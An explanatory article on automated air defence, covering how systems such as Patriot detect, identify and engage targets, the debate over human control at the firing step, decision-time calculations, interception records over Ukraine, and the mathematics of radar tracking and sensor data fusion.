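# Automated air defence and the human decision to fire

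## How air defence works and where a person can stand in it

Air defence protects people, bases, ships and cities from aircraft, drones, rockets, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Radars and other sensors find the attackers, missiles or guns shoot at them, and computers carry out most of the steps in between. Some systems can detect a target and fire at it without a person approving the shot. Warships have carried guns that can do this since about 1980, and the US Army's Patriot missile system has had a setting that allows it since entering service a few years later.

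An air defence system has four main parts, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how much control crews have over these weapons. Sensors, mostly radars, search the sky. A command post holds the computers and the crew. Launchers carry the interceptors, the missiles or shells that destroy the target. Armed forces usually combine several systems of different ranges into one defence, so that a long-range missile battery and a short-range gun can cover the same place.

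Together, these parts detect an object, track it, identify it, evaluate the threat, assign a weapon, fire, and assess the result. This sequence is called the engagement chain.

### One missile, step by step

Suppose a cruise missile, in effect a small pilotless jet with a warhead, is flying towards an airfield guarded by a Patriot battery. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for crews, describes how an early version of the system dealt with an attacker. The Army has since introduced new radars, missiles and software, but Bode and Watts give much the same order of steps for air defence in general.

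The battery has one radar, a control station on a truck and up to eight launchers. During a battle only the control station has people in it. An officer and an assistant sit at two consoles; one starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft. A third soldier runs communications.

The radar antenna stays fixed while a computer in the control station steers the beam electronically across a sector of sky. An echo that stands out from the background becomes a detection. The crew's part is to set beforehand the lowest angle at which the radar will search, based on maps and the surrounding ground. This angle matters because a low-flying cruise missile can pass under a beam that points too high.

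A single radar echo gives little more than an object's position. The software therefore sends the beam back to the object repeatedly and uses the detections to build a track, a running estimate of the object's position and velocity. A data link carries the track to the battalion's command post, where another computer compares it with tracks from neighbouring batteries to determine whether two radars have detected the same object. Operators can delete a track or order a new comparison, but the U.S. Army advises against ordering one in normal conditions because the computer repeats the comparison anyway.

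Identification labels each track as a friend, an unknown or a hostile. The battery sends a coded radio signal, called IFF (identification friend or foe), and friendly aircraft reply automatically. In automatic identification mode, the software also keeps a points total for each track. It adds points when the object meets friendly criteria, such as staying in a safe-passage corridor, and subtracts them for signs of hostility, which can include jamming or a sudden appearance at low altitude. Every few seconds it recalculates the total and assigns a label based on the result. There are three fixed sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight path can get a different label under each. The cruise missile doesn't reply to the IFF signal or stay in a corridor, so its total falls until the software labels it hostile. An operator can overrule the software's label,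 but if an object gives a valid reply to the military's own IFF code, the software marks it a "true friend" whatever label it had before.

Before any evaluation of the threat, the software checks whether the rules permit an automatic shot. Commanders give each volume of airspace a status. Under "weapons free" the system may fire automatically at hostiles and unknowns, under "weapons tight" only at hostiles, and under "weapons hold" at nothing, although an operator can still engage a hostile target by hand. If the missile passes this check, the software looks for defended places within its reach and calculates how long the battery can wait:

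time to last launch = time for the target to reach the airfield − flight time of the interceptor

In a hypothetical example, a missile is 90 seconds from an airfield and an interceptor needs 35 seconds to reach it, so the battery has 55 seconds to launch. A launch at the end of that time only just succeeds, and if the battery launches any later, the missile may reach the airfield first. The software ranks the target among other threats by urgency and by the importance of what they threaten, and it updates the ranking once a second.

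Weapon assignment is a calculation too. For each target on the list, the computer predicts where an interceptor launched at that moment would meet it. If that point lies outside the battery's coverage, the target comes off the list. A similar calculation at the battalion's command post shows which battery should fire.

Next, either an operator or the system itself orders the launch, depending on the mode. The steps that follow are automatic in either case. The launcher runs through a countdown, and the interceptor flies on commands from the ground. Close to the target, the older Patriot missile detects radar energy reflected from the target and sends its measurements to the control station, whose computer sends back steering corrections. The crew can still abort the missile in flight. Finally, the system records whether the target is a confirmed or a probable kill. If the interceptor misses,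 the battery has to repeat the last steps with less time left.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control describe a person's role at the firing step. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon fires only if that person approves the shot. A person is *on the loop* if the weapon fires unless that person stops it in time. People are *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene in the individual shot.

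Patriot offers the first two arrangements. In semi-automatic mode, the software finds and ranks the targets, but an operator must press a button to engage each one. In automatic mode, the system works down the list and fires unless the operators watching it override it. They can still pick targets by hand. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, treats the step from one mode to the other as a break in the history of air defence (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). He saw semi-automatic Patriot as a slightly more computerised version of Hawk, the missile system before it. The automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence an engagement.

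Accounts of the same weapon can conflict because they describe different modes. CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, presents the final launch decision as the only step that needs a person, which is true only in semi-automatic mode. Writers also use the labels differently. Bode and Watts, following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, describe a crew as on the loop when a program selects the target and then waits for approval, but the definitions above place that crew in the loop. Official assurances can also be ambiguous. Bode and Watts quote a 2014 British parliamentary answer that a human must authorise weapons release for Phalanx, an automatic gun on warships. The answer did not specify whether that meant approving each burst or switching the gun to automatic.

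Firing is in any case only one step, and each step has its own degree of automation. A Patriot crew sets the identification mode separately from the engagement mode, so there are four combinations. Take automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. A person presses the button, but the target is one that software has found, labelled hostile and put at the top of a list. Now reverse the settings. In manual identification mode every track starts as unknown, and under "weapons tight" the system does not fire automatically at unknowns. No automatic shot can follow until an operator, or a headquarters above the battery, has labelled the target hostile. This second crew is only on the loop, yet a human judgement about what the target is will normally come before every shot. The first crew approves every shot and may have made no such judgement at all. (The U.S. Army preferred automatic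 identification, which it considered faster, more reliable and more consistent than an operator's.)

"Removing the human" can therefore mean that people no longer approve each shot, that they can no longer even veto one, or that they keep both powers but hand over to software the judgement they depend on. It can also mean letting software help decide which targets not to fire at. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets and shells, predicts where each one will land and recommends no launch against those heading for open ground (Watts and Bode, 2021, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*). Even if the crew approves every launch, software makes much of the decision about which rockets to let through. In all these settings, people have still drawn the corridors, ranked the defended places and chosen the wartime points beforehand.

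### From gunsights to networks

In the Second World War, people did most of this by hand. Gunners kept enemy aircraft in their sights themselves, and the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight did only one calculation for them, correcting for the distance an aircraft would travel before the shells arrived. In the Battle of Britain, headquarters staff filtered and plotted radar reports before passing them on to the fighter squadrons.

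Long-range ballistic missiles left people less time to decide whether to fire. *History of ABM Development*, Bell Laboratories' account of its work on anti-ballistic missiles, describes a study that began in 1955 for the US Army. The engineers had to plan for warheads arriving at 24,000 feet (about 7.3 kilometres) per second, and for perhaps 20 targets a minute. By December they had concluded that there would be time only for a fully automatic defence, with people keeping only a veto. Early warning, 10 to 15 minutes ahead, could be coordinated fairly loosely, but the parts of the defence would have to work in close coordination once it had acquired a target.

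That line of work led to Safeguard, a missile defence with nuclear-armed interceptors that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. People had a definite role in it, but mostly at the start. Once they had authorised it to fire, in Hawley's words, "the computer fought the air battle." *Ballistic-Missile Defense*, a technical description of the system, puts the President at the head of the chain of command that could initiate or veto its response. According to the chapter *Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, the operations centre of the continental air defence commander entered the authority to use the weapons after the President had released them. The chapter *Data Processing System* records that operators also had consoles where they could monitor the automatic operation and take manual control if required.

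Patriot's automatic mode descends from this design, though the evidence is one conversation, in which a systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic from Safeguard's. Hawley thinks the logic suited Safeguard, which would have engaged the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, but not Patriot, which works in lower, more crowded air where a track is easier to misidentify. The Army seems to have agreed at first, since its early guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. By 1987 the manual left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because the missiles came too fast for them to handle each engagement directly. Hawley dates the Army's unwarranted trust in the mode to that campaign.

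Navies came to automatic fire by another route. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with missiles that flew low over the water. The United States later developed Phalanx, a gun that serves as a ship's last line of defence. It entered service at the end of the 1970s, and more than 850 had been built by 2017. The Dutch Goalkeeper does the same job. Its manufacturer, Thales, advertises that it performs the whole process from surveillance to destruction automatically, including the choice of the next target. Watts and Bode list a reported response time of five to six seconds. A sailor may well be on the loop of such a gun, but for any single burst that differs little from being out of the loop.

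The US Army is now connecting Patriot to a network, the Integrated Battle Command System, which lets a battery complete an engagement using targeting data from other units' sensors. A crew that fires this way may be relying on a radar it does not operate. In a test in December 2019, Patriot missiles on this network intercepted two cruise missile targets, and CSIS reports two more interceptions in August 2020.

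Air defence systems are now ordinary military equipment. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 89 states that had them in 2017, a figure that Bode and Watts still used in 2021. Other counts are narrower. Watts and Bode found that at least 60 states had operated one or more of the 28 systems in their catalogue, and CSIS lists 18 countries that own Patriot or have agreed to buy it. These are all counts of ownership. Armed forces publish little about how many states ever switch their systems to automatic, or how often.

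Those who would let the machine fire argue that a crew facing ballistic missiles, or many weapons at once, cannot judge each target before it lands, so a defence that waits for approval will let some through. Hawley, despite his warnings about Patriot, accepts that mass missile attacks call for near-autonomous operation, and Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then head of the US Missile Defense Agency, saw in 2019 "no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence". An operator who knows only what the software displays may only delay the shot. Those who want a person to decide argue that software applies fixed criteria to ambiguous cases and that a wrong label can kill within seconds, as in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three aircrew. A person may know something missing from the data, such as that a damaged friendly aircraft is returning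 with its IFF equipment out of action. Bode and Watts add that time pressure can reduce approval to a brief chance to veto, and they want international law to prohibit weapons whose operators cannot both understand the situation and question the machine's choice of target.

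## How much time there is to decide

The argument that a crew cannot judge each target before it lands depends on how many seconds the crew has. An estimate for a single attacker begins with the time to last launch (time to impact minus interceptor flight time), measured from the moment of detection:

time to decide = time to last launch − time to form a track and identify the object

The defence also has to hit the target some distance away, so time runs out a little before impact, when the target passes the last acceptable point for interception.

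### A time budget for one missile

For a low-flying attacker, the curve of the Earth largely determines when detection happens. Radar waves travel almost straight while the surface falls away beneath them, so even a very powerful radar on the ground or on a ship cannot detect an object below its horizon. The greatest distance at which it can detect one is roughly

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the object in metres. The formula follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Seen from a height h above a sphere of radius R, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away, and the formula adds the horizon distance of the radar to that of the object. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards. Engineers allow for this by using a radius a third larger than the Earth's real one, which gives the factor 4.12.

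A ship with a radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 km away. At Mach 3, or 1.02 km per second near sea level, the missile arrives 27 seconds later. If the ship has to hit it at least 5 km away, it must do so within 22 seconds of detection. An interceptor that flies at 1 km per second needs five seconds to cover that distance, so the ship has about 17 seconds before it must fire. If forming a track took four seconds and identification six, a person would have seven seconds to notice the target, understand the display and decide.

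Other attackers leave very different amounts of time:

| Attacker | Its height | Its speed | Radar height | Appears at | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 3 missile | 5 m | 1.02 km/s | 20 m | 28 km | 27 seconds |
| Jet-powered drone | 100 m | 400 km/h | 20 m | 60 km | 9 minutes |
| Propeller drone | 100 m | 50 m/s (180 km/h) | 20 m | 60 km | 20 minutes |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle | 40 km | 2 km/s | 20 m | 840 km | 7 minutes |
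| Mach 3 missile | 5 m | 1.02 km/s | 9,000 m | 400 km | 6.5 minutes |

The glide vehicle is twice as fast as the Mach 3 missile but gives about 15 times as much warning because it flies much higher. If two attackers fly at the same height, the faster one gives less warning. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026), warned that Russia's jet-powered drones, which fly at around 400 km per hour, leave less time for detection and interception. It counted 1,935 interceptions of the jet-powered Shahed-238 in September and 2,688 in October (*Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*, 2026).

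These figures are simplified, and most of the simplifications overstate the time available to the defence. In the calculations, the radar detects the object the moment it crosses the horizon, with no interference from hills, high waves or jamming. The attacker flies straight in at constant speed, the interceptor reaches full speed at once, and nothing else is attacking. Immediate detection is especially doubtful for small drones, which reflect little radar energy. If the radar detects the propeller drone only at 10 km, the time available falls from 20 minutes to just over three.

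The time needed for tracking and identification is the hardest part to estimate, and faster computers may hardly reduce it. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a simulated defence that required radar and a radio-frequency sensor to agree before it treated an intruder as a threat. Confirmation came an average of 12.2 seconds after the first observation, with human deliberation set to zero. An acoustic sensor detected the intruder first, the radio-frequency sensor about seven seconds later and the radar about 11 seconds after the first detection. Combining the reports took less than a millisecond, and nearly all the delay came from waiting for the intruder to come within radar range. The defence could have acted sooner by relying on one sensor, but with less evidence that the threat was real.

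An attacker can also lengthen this stage on purpose. Shammi Thakur's essay *Why Missile Defence Now Depends On Resilient Sensors And Command Networks* (2026) lists ways to do it, such as feeding sensors ambiguous signals or lowering the defender's confidence in a track.

### Raising the sensor

A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres would detect the same Mach 3 missile from about 400 km away. If the ship still intercepted it at 5 km with the same interceptor, the time to decide would grow from 17 seconds to more than six minutes. The same crew would then have time to check the track, call another unit and think.

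This works only if the aircraft is already in the air when the attack comes. Its radar also has to distinguish a small missile from sea echoes, and the ship has to receive the track soon enough and in enough detail to use it. Ukraine has airborne as well as ground radars, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. A navy facing the 27-second problem can automate the ship's reaction, or it can pay to keep a radar in the air and leave the decision with a person. It can also do both, in case the aircraft is absent or shot down.

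### Why hypersonic weapons are hard to predict

In 2017, before hypersonic missiles entered service, Paul Bradbeer, a sales manager at the British electronic-warfare company MASS, argued that they would arrive too fast for traditional responses with a person in the loop (Chuter 2017, *Navies must focus on auto EW systems to survive hypersonic missiles*). He was arguing for automated jamming and other countermeasures, which was his company's field.

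A missile's flight path matters as well as its speed. A glide vehicle rides up on a rocket, separates from it and glides to its target. It is no faster than a ballistic warhead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Unlike the warhead, it can change course after release, and it usually flies lower. The 20-metre radar could detect a warhead 300 km up from about 2,300 km away, if it was powerful enough, but the glide vehicle in the table stays below the radar's horizon until it is 840 km away.

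Because the glide vehicle can turn, a defender learns late where it will hit. If it turns by 10 degrees when it first appears, 840 km away, it comes down about 150 km from where it was heading. The same turn at 60 km, half a minute before impact, moves the impact point by only about 10 km. A commander who sees the vehicle when it first appears therefore has seven minutes before impact, but can't yet tell which city or base it will hit, or which battery should prepare to fire.

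Interceptors face a similar problem. If one flies for 50 seconds towards a predicted meeting point while the vehicle accelerates sideways at 1 g, the acceleration of a falling object, the vehicle ends up about 12 km from where the computer expected it. The interceptor can correct its course only as far as its agility and fuel allow.

Manoeuvring also slows an attacking weapon. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a study of weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit, considers a glide vehicle released on such a path. Pulling up into level flight at about 50 km altitude would slow the vehicle by more than 1 km per second, and flying its full range would then take more than 20 minutes.

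Weapons this fast may be easier to identify than slower ones. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, point out that slower aircraft are easier to confuse with commercial traffic. No airliner flies at 2 km per second, so the attackers that leave the least time often need the least human judgement to identify, as long as the track is right. A mistaken track can make an aircraft look like a missile, and the short deadline then leaves little chance to notice the error.

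Infrared satellites can extend the warning because they detect heat from above. China's DF-17 missile, which carries a glide vehicle, has an estimated range of 1,500 to 2,000 km. At an average of 2 km per second, a 2,000 km flight takes about 17 minutes, and the 20-metre radar would detect the missile only for the last seven. A satellite that detected the launch within the first minute would add about nine minutes of warning. During that time the defence would know that something was coming, but not where it would land.

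Tracking the vehicle after its rocket burns out is harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) quotes former Pentagon research chief Mike Griffin as saying that hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than the objects US satellites normally track from geostationary orbit, far above the Earth. The United States is therefore building satellites for lower orbits. Some have a wide view and are meant to cue others with a narrower but more sensitive view, which would supply data precise enough to guide an interceptor. In March 2025 the Missile Defense Agency and the US Navy used data from the more sensitive type to detect and track a manoeuvring hypersonic target, but they only simulated the engagement.

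US law calls for the interceptor planned for this job to have a first operational capability by the end of 2029, but reports suggest that delivery could slip to 2035. Some analysts also doubt that the present US command system could process the satellite data quickly enough to stop such a weapon, and extra warning does not help the person deciding until the data has been turned into a track.

### Time for a second shot

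Interceptors can miss, so ideally there is time to see the result of the first shot and fire again if necessary. To hit the Mach 3 missile 5 km from the ship, the second interceptor must launch while the missile is still about 10 km away. If it takes three seconds to notice the miss and launch again, the first interceptor must meet the missile about 13 km from the ship. The first interceptor takes 13 seconds to fly that far, so it must launch when the missile is 26.6 km away, about one second after the missile comes over the horizon.

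One second is too short to form a track, let alone for a person to approve the shot. In this example, if someone takes time to consider the first shot, the ship loses the chance to fire a second.

A defender can launch two interceptors together, or launch one and fire the second only if the first misses. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, independently of the other, both methods stop 91% of attackers, but the second uses an average of 1.3 interceptors per attacker instead of two. It also takes longer, so early detection can save interceptors as well as give people more time to decide. If people use the extra seconds to decide, there may not be enough time left to see whether the first interceptor hits before firing the second.

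### What timing studies have found

In 2020 Jones and three other students at the US Naval Postgraduate School used simulations to estimate how much of the engagement chain a defence would need to automate. They split the chain into 17 steps, from collecting data to authorising another attack, and gave each step a level of automation from 1, where a person does everything, to 10, where the computer decides alone. They built three scenarios from published missile speeds and radar ranges, and ran each set-up 1,000 times.

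| Scenario | Attacker | Time available | Who decides | Time per step | Runs that beat the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stress | Chinese WZ-8 drone | 58.65 minutes | People, at every step | 3.45 minutes | 100% |
| Moderate stress, first version | Chinese DF-21D missile | 9.72 minutes | People at the riskiest steps | Varied | 0% |
| Moderate stress, second version | Chinese DF-21D missile | 9.72 minutes | Software does more in six steps | Varied | 100% |
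| High stress | Chinese DF-17 missile | 1.51 minutes | Software, at every step | 0.09 minutes (about 5 seconds) | 83.5% |

In the moderate case, the students first set the level of automation for each step according to how much harm a mistake could do. Software collected data and updated tracks on its own, but people made the decisions when checking for nearby friendly forces and selecting the attack. Every run failed because the missile landed before the attack had been selected. The students then increased the automation of six steps, including the two they had rated most dangerous to automate, and every run succeeded.

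That result is weaker than it looks because the students never measured how long a person or a computer takes. They divided the drone's 58.65 minutes by 17 and assumed that a person needs the resulting 3.45 minutes for each step. They derived the computer's five seconds from the 1.51-minute scenario in the same way. If they had chosen a slower drone, their simulated people would have been slower too. The failures in the moderate case show that the assumed times did not fit. They show little about what real crews can do, since a crew does not need 3.45 minutes to send a fire command.

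The simulation also assumed that the radar always detected the attacker, that the weapon always hit, and that the attacker flew straight at constant speed. Each weapon engagement took one second, so the model left out nearly all of an interceptor's flight. The chain included a second attack, but the software could not simulate a failed first one. The inputs are also inconsistent, because 9.72 minutes at the assumed speed corresponds to a flight of 2,000 km, while the students' table lists the missile's range as 12,000 km. The students recommended collecting real data on human decision times as future work.

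In *Space-based Missile Defense*, Wright (2026) calculates how a fixed delay would affect a defence that uses satellites to fire interceptors at long-range missiles in the boost phase, while their rocket motors are still burning. A solid-fuel missile burns for about three minutes. Early-warning satellites cannot reliably detect it for the first 30 seconds, and estimating where an interceptor could meet it takes about 15 more. The defence could therefore fire 45 seconds after launch at the earliest. The interceptor must hit the missile about five seconds before the motors stop, so it has 130 seconds to fly.

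Wright then adds 30 seconds of decision time, which cuts the interceptor's flight time to 100 seconds. To cover the same distance, the interceptor has to fly faster and carry much more fuel. In a constellation of 2,000 evenly spaced satellites, each satellite's mass rises from 855 to 2,490 kg. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had proposed placing 2,000 satellites in groups of five, which leaves wider gaps. With the 30-second wait, an interceptor accelerating at 15 g could not cross those gaps in time. Even without the wait, each satellite would need a mass of almost 20 tonnes, compared with the 40 to 80 kg the company had in mind.

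Wright argues against firing at once, although these figures seem to favour it. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch the missile travels less than 10 km, too little to show clearly what type it is or where it is going. Firing this early might waste one of the few interceptors within reach on a missile that poses no serious threat, and the interceptor would need extra fuel to correct its course. By 75 seconds the missile has travelled about 70 km and its first stage has burnt out, which helps to identify it. The 30 seconds would therefore be useful even to a fully automatic system.

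### Intercepting fast missiles over Ukraine

Combat evidence from the war in Ukraine is hard to interpret. Russia attacked Kyiv in three waves on the night before 24 September 2026, using Iskander ballistic missiles and Zircon missiles, which Russia describes as hypersonic. President Volodymyr Zelensky reported that Ukraine had intercepted 60% of the ballistic missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Zelensky* (2026). The military counted four Zircons and three Iskanders among the missiles shot down. Results vary widely between attacks. *NATO dotrzymało słowa, Ukraina strąciła wszystkie superpociski Rosji* (2026), from the Polish site Geekweek Interia, reported in June that Ukraine had stopped every missile in an attack on Kyiv, including Zircons. Zelensky said in September, however, that the interception rate had been zero at some moments that year.

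The interception rate looks much lower over longer periods. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) compares 26 interceptions between September and November with an estimated 331 launches of ballistic and hypersonic missiles. The estimate comes from an open-source research group because Ukraine's air force does not publish launch numbers. The 8% is probably a little too low, because NV's figures for September and October, eight and 11, match the defence ministry's counts of intercepted Iskander-M and KN-23 ballistic missiles alone. The ministry also counted eight intercepted Zircons in September and one in October, which would raise the rate to about 11%.

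A low interception rate does not show that crews ran out of time. Sources told the *Financial Times*, according to NV, that nearly every ballistic missile was getting through because Patriot launchers were empty, and a crew without interceptors cannot stop a missile however quickly it decides. *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026) contrasts ballistic missiles with slow drones, most of which Ukraine intercepts using mobile fire teams and interceptor drones. The drones leave crews more time, but Ukraine can also use cheaper and more plentiful weapons against them.

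*Russia's Zircon May Not Be A Hypersonic Cruise Missile After All* (Newdick, 2026) questions the missile's usual classification after a Ukrainian intelligence report. *Україна може збивати російські ракети "Циркон", але є проблема* (РБК-Україна, 2026) reports that Ukraine can shoot down Zircons on a ballistic path but often lacks suitable means. A missile on such a path is easier to predict than one that manoeuvres throughout its flight, so shooting it down is weaker evidence that defences can stop glide vehicles.

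The counts are also uncertain. A daily tally in *Росія не припиняє атаки* (2026), published by Ukraine's state news agency, Укрінформ, grouped the Zircon with the Onyx, a different anti-ship missile, so some of the Zircons counted may have been Onyxes. The Russian military analyst Alexander Stepanov said in July that Ukraine had never intercepted a Zircon, according to *Эксперт Степанов* (2026) in the state newspaper Российская газета. That contradicts the Ukrainian accounts, and both governments have an interest in the answer. The Ukrainian ministry's monthly totals include no glide vehicles and do not show whether the Patriot crews approved each shot or let the system fire automatically.

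## Combining radar, satellite and radio data into one air picture

A deadline calculated from a track is only as accurate as the track. Crews usually work from an air picture, a display of tracks with positions, velocities and identities, rather than from raw radar echoes. Software builds the picture by data fusion, combining reports from several sensors into one set of tracks.

### What each sensor measures and misses

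| Source | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance, direction, and speed towards or away from the antenna | Objects below the horizon, many very small drones, and whose aircraft it is |
| Infrared satellite | Direction of a heat source, above all a burning rocket motor | Distance, if it works alone, and most objects that give off little heat |
| Passive radio receiver | Direction and type of a radio signal | Anything that does not transmit, and distance, if it works alone |
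| IFF | A coded reply from a friendly aircraft | Friends with faulty equipment or the wrong code |
| Civil transponder | Identity code, altitude and often position, as the aircraft reports them | Aircraft with the transponder off, and errors in the report itself |
| Camera | Direction and appearance | Distance, if it works alone, and objects behind cloud or fog |
| Microphone | Engine noise and its rough direction | Quiet or distant objects |

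Radar supplies most of the positions in the air picture. It times the echo, which often gives the distance to within tens of metres, but it measures direction less precisely. An angular error of 0.1 degrees shifts the measured position of an object 100 km away by about 175 metres to one side.

Small drones are a particular problem for radar because their echoes are about as strong as those of birds, according to *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026). A drone's spinning propellers add small frequency shifts to its echo, known as micro-Doppler, which help to tell the two apart. Drones lighter than 249 grams return such weak echoes that false alarms become more likely, according to *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). The method in that paper instead detects the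 drone's radio signals, which are much less affected by its size and the weather.

Microphones can detect drones flying below a radar's horizon. Lithuania has deployed Sky Fortress, a Ukrainian acoustic network, after repeated incursions by Russian drones (Cazalet, *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system*, 2026). The pilot version also uses radio signals, according to Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026). But sound takes about 10 seconds to travel 3.4 km, and in that time a drone flying at 50 metres per second moves 500 metres. A microphone is therefore better at cueing another sensor than at guiding a weapon.

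IFF and civil transponders identify an aircraft only if it cooperates, so silence is weak evidence that it is hostile. An airliner, for example, cannot answer a military code.

### Putting reports on the same map and clock

Before software can compare two reports, it has to express them in the same coordinates and for the same moment, a step called registration. If one radar's north setting is wrong by half a degree, it places every object 100 km away about 870 metres to one side of its true position. Taking more measurements doesn't reduce this error, because it is the same each time.

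Combining reports also requires accurate timing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook whose tracking methods apply equally to aircraft, gives the example of a radar report that arrives at 1.030 seconds but describes the situation at 1.000. Software that used the arrival time would misplace a Mach 3 missile by about 30 metres. If the clocks were a full second apart, the error would be a kilometre. The textbook's remedy is to keep a short history of each track, so that the software can insert a late report at the time of measurement and recalculate everything after it.

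A sensor's alignment also drifts, since heat, wear and new firmware can shift its settings. Software can allow for this by assuming a larger error. It can also estimate the misalignment continuously along with the track, so that it does not treat a constant offset as movement of the target.

### Predicting, matching and starting tracks

Between detections, the software predicts where each object should be:

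predicted position = last position + velocity × elapsed time

The prediction becomes less certain as time passes, because the aircraft may turn or accelerate, and somebody has to decide how much manoeuvring to allow for. *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when that allowance is wrong. The trackers drew a region around each estimate of a drone's position and velocity that should have contained the true values 95% of the time. When the drone's movements differed strongly from the assumed ones, the region contained them only 66% of the time. Resetting the allowance using the trackers' past prediction errors raised the figure to 90%. This improved the stated uncertainty, on which all the later steps depend, but did not measurably improve the position estimates.

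Next, the software matches detections to tracks. In a simple example using only distance, the software predicts that an aircraft is 20,000 metres away, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 100 metres, and the radar's typical error is 50 metres. The gap between prediction and detection should typically be about √(100² + 50²) = 112 metres. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, 99% of correct detections fall within 288 metres of the prediction. This interval is called the gate, and the software doesn't use detections outside it to update the track.

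Tracks can be confused when two aircraft fly through each other's gates. The simplest method pairs detections with tracks so that the total distance between them is smallest, and does not revise the pairings later. If it pairs them wrongly, each track continues smoothly on the display but follows the other aircraft. The tracks keep their old labels, so a hostile aircraft may be labelled friendly and a friendly one hostile.

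Other methods put off the choice. One updates each track with a weighted average of all the detections in its gate and increases the track's stated error to match. Another keeps several versions of the picture and drops the unlikely ones as more detections come in. Gammelli and colleagues also recommend comparing appearance as well as movement, and an air defence system could compare micro-Doppler signatures in the same way. Waiting for more detections is safer than guessing, but a ship with 17 seconds to fire has little time to do so.

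A detection that fits no track may be a new object or a false echo. A common type of rule confirms a track only after enough detections, such as three in five scans. If a false echo appears in the right place in 5% of scans, the three-in-five rule creates a false track about once in 860 tries. A real object that the radar detects in 80% of scans gets a track 94% of the time. These figures assume that false echoes occur at random. Interference from another transmitter may repeat from scan to scan, in which case three detections in five are very weak evidence of a real object.

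When detections stop, the software continues the track on prediction alone for a limited time. An unexpected acceleration of 1 g moves an aircraft almost 500 metres from its predicted position in 10 seconds, so the software has to widen the gate, the area around the predicted position in which it accepts a detection as belonging to the track. A wider gate is more likely to include another aircraft's detection, which is one way tracks can swap after an interruption.

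### The update

Once a detection has passed the gate, the software combines it with the prediction, usually with a Kalman filter. In one dimension, P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and R is the variance of the detection:

K = P / (P + R)

new position = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

Suppose the radar detects the aircraft from the example at 20,100 metres. K is 10,000 / 12,500 = 0.8, so the estimate moves 80% of the way from the prediction to the detection, to 20,080 metres. The new variance is 2,000, which corresponds to a typical error of 45 metres.

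The same arithmetic combines two sensors. Each report gets a weight proportional to one divided by its variance, a rule called inverse-variance weighting:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

For independent errors of 100 and 50 metres, the right-hand side is 1/10,000 + 1/2,500 = 1/2,000, so the combined error is again about 45 metres. The less accurate sensor gets only a fifth of the weight but still improves the result.

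### Merging tracks without counting a report twice

Units often exchange finished tracks because these need much less bandwidth than raw detections. The software then has to decide whether two tracks describe the same object. If each track has a typical error of 50 metres, two tracks of the same object will typically be about 71 metres apart, so a gap of 100 metres is normal. But a radar misaligned by half a degree puts its track about 870 metres away at a range of 100 kilometres, and the picture shows two aircraft where there is only one. The IFF reply may be attached to only one of the tracks, making the duplicate look like an unidentified aircraft that isn't replying.

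US forces could not match tracks from different systems in the 2003 Iraq war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined how Patriot had worked with radar aircraft and warships. It found that the links and methods needed to share and match tracks were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that the systems did this routinely.

Matching creates a new risk that the software will count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a radar produces a report with an error of 50 metres and a neighbouring unit passes on a copy. If the software treats the copy as an independent measurement, it adds the inverse squares of the two errors (1/2,500 + 1/2,500 = 1/1,250) and calculates an error of 35 metres. The real error is still 50 metres, because the copy contains no new measurement. Ten identical reports would reduce the stated error to 16 metres. The dot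 on the display does not move, so an operator has little chance of noticing. The gate also shrinks, so correct detections may fall outside it, and the software can then lose the track or start a duplicate.

Reports can also overlap only in part. If two sensors each have an error of σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average is

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If two position estimates each have an error of 50 metres and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average has an error of 43 metres. Software that assumes the errors are independent would show 35 metres.

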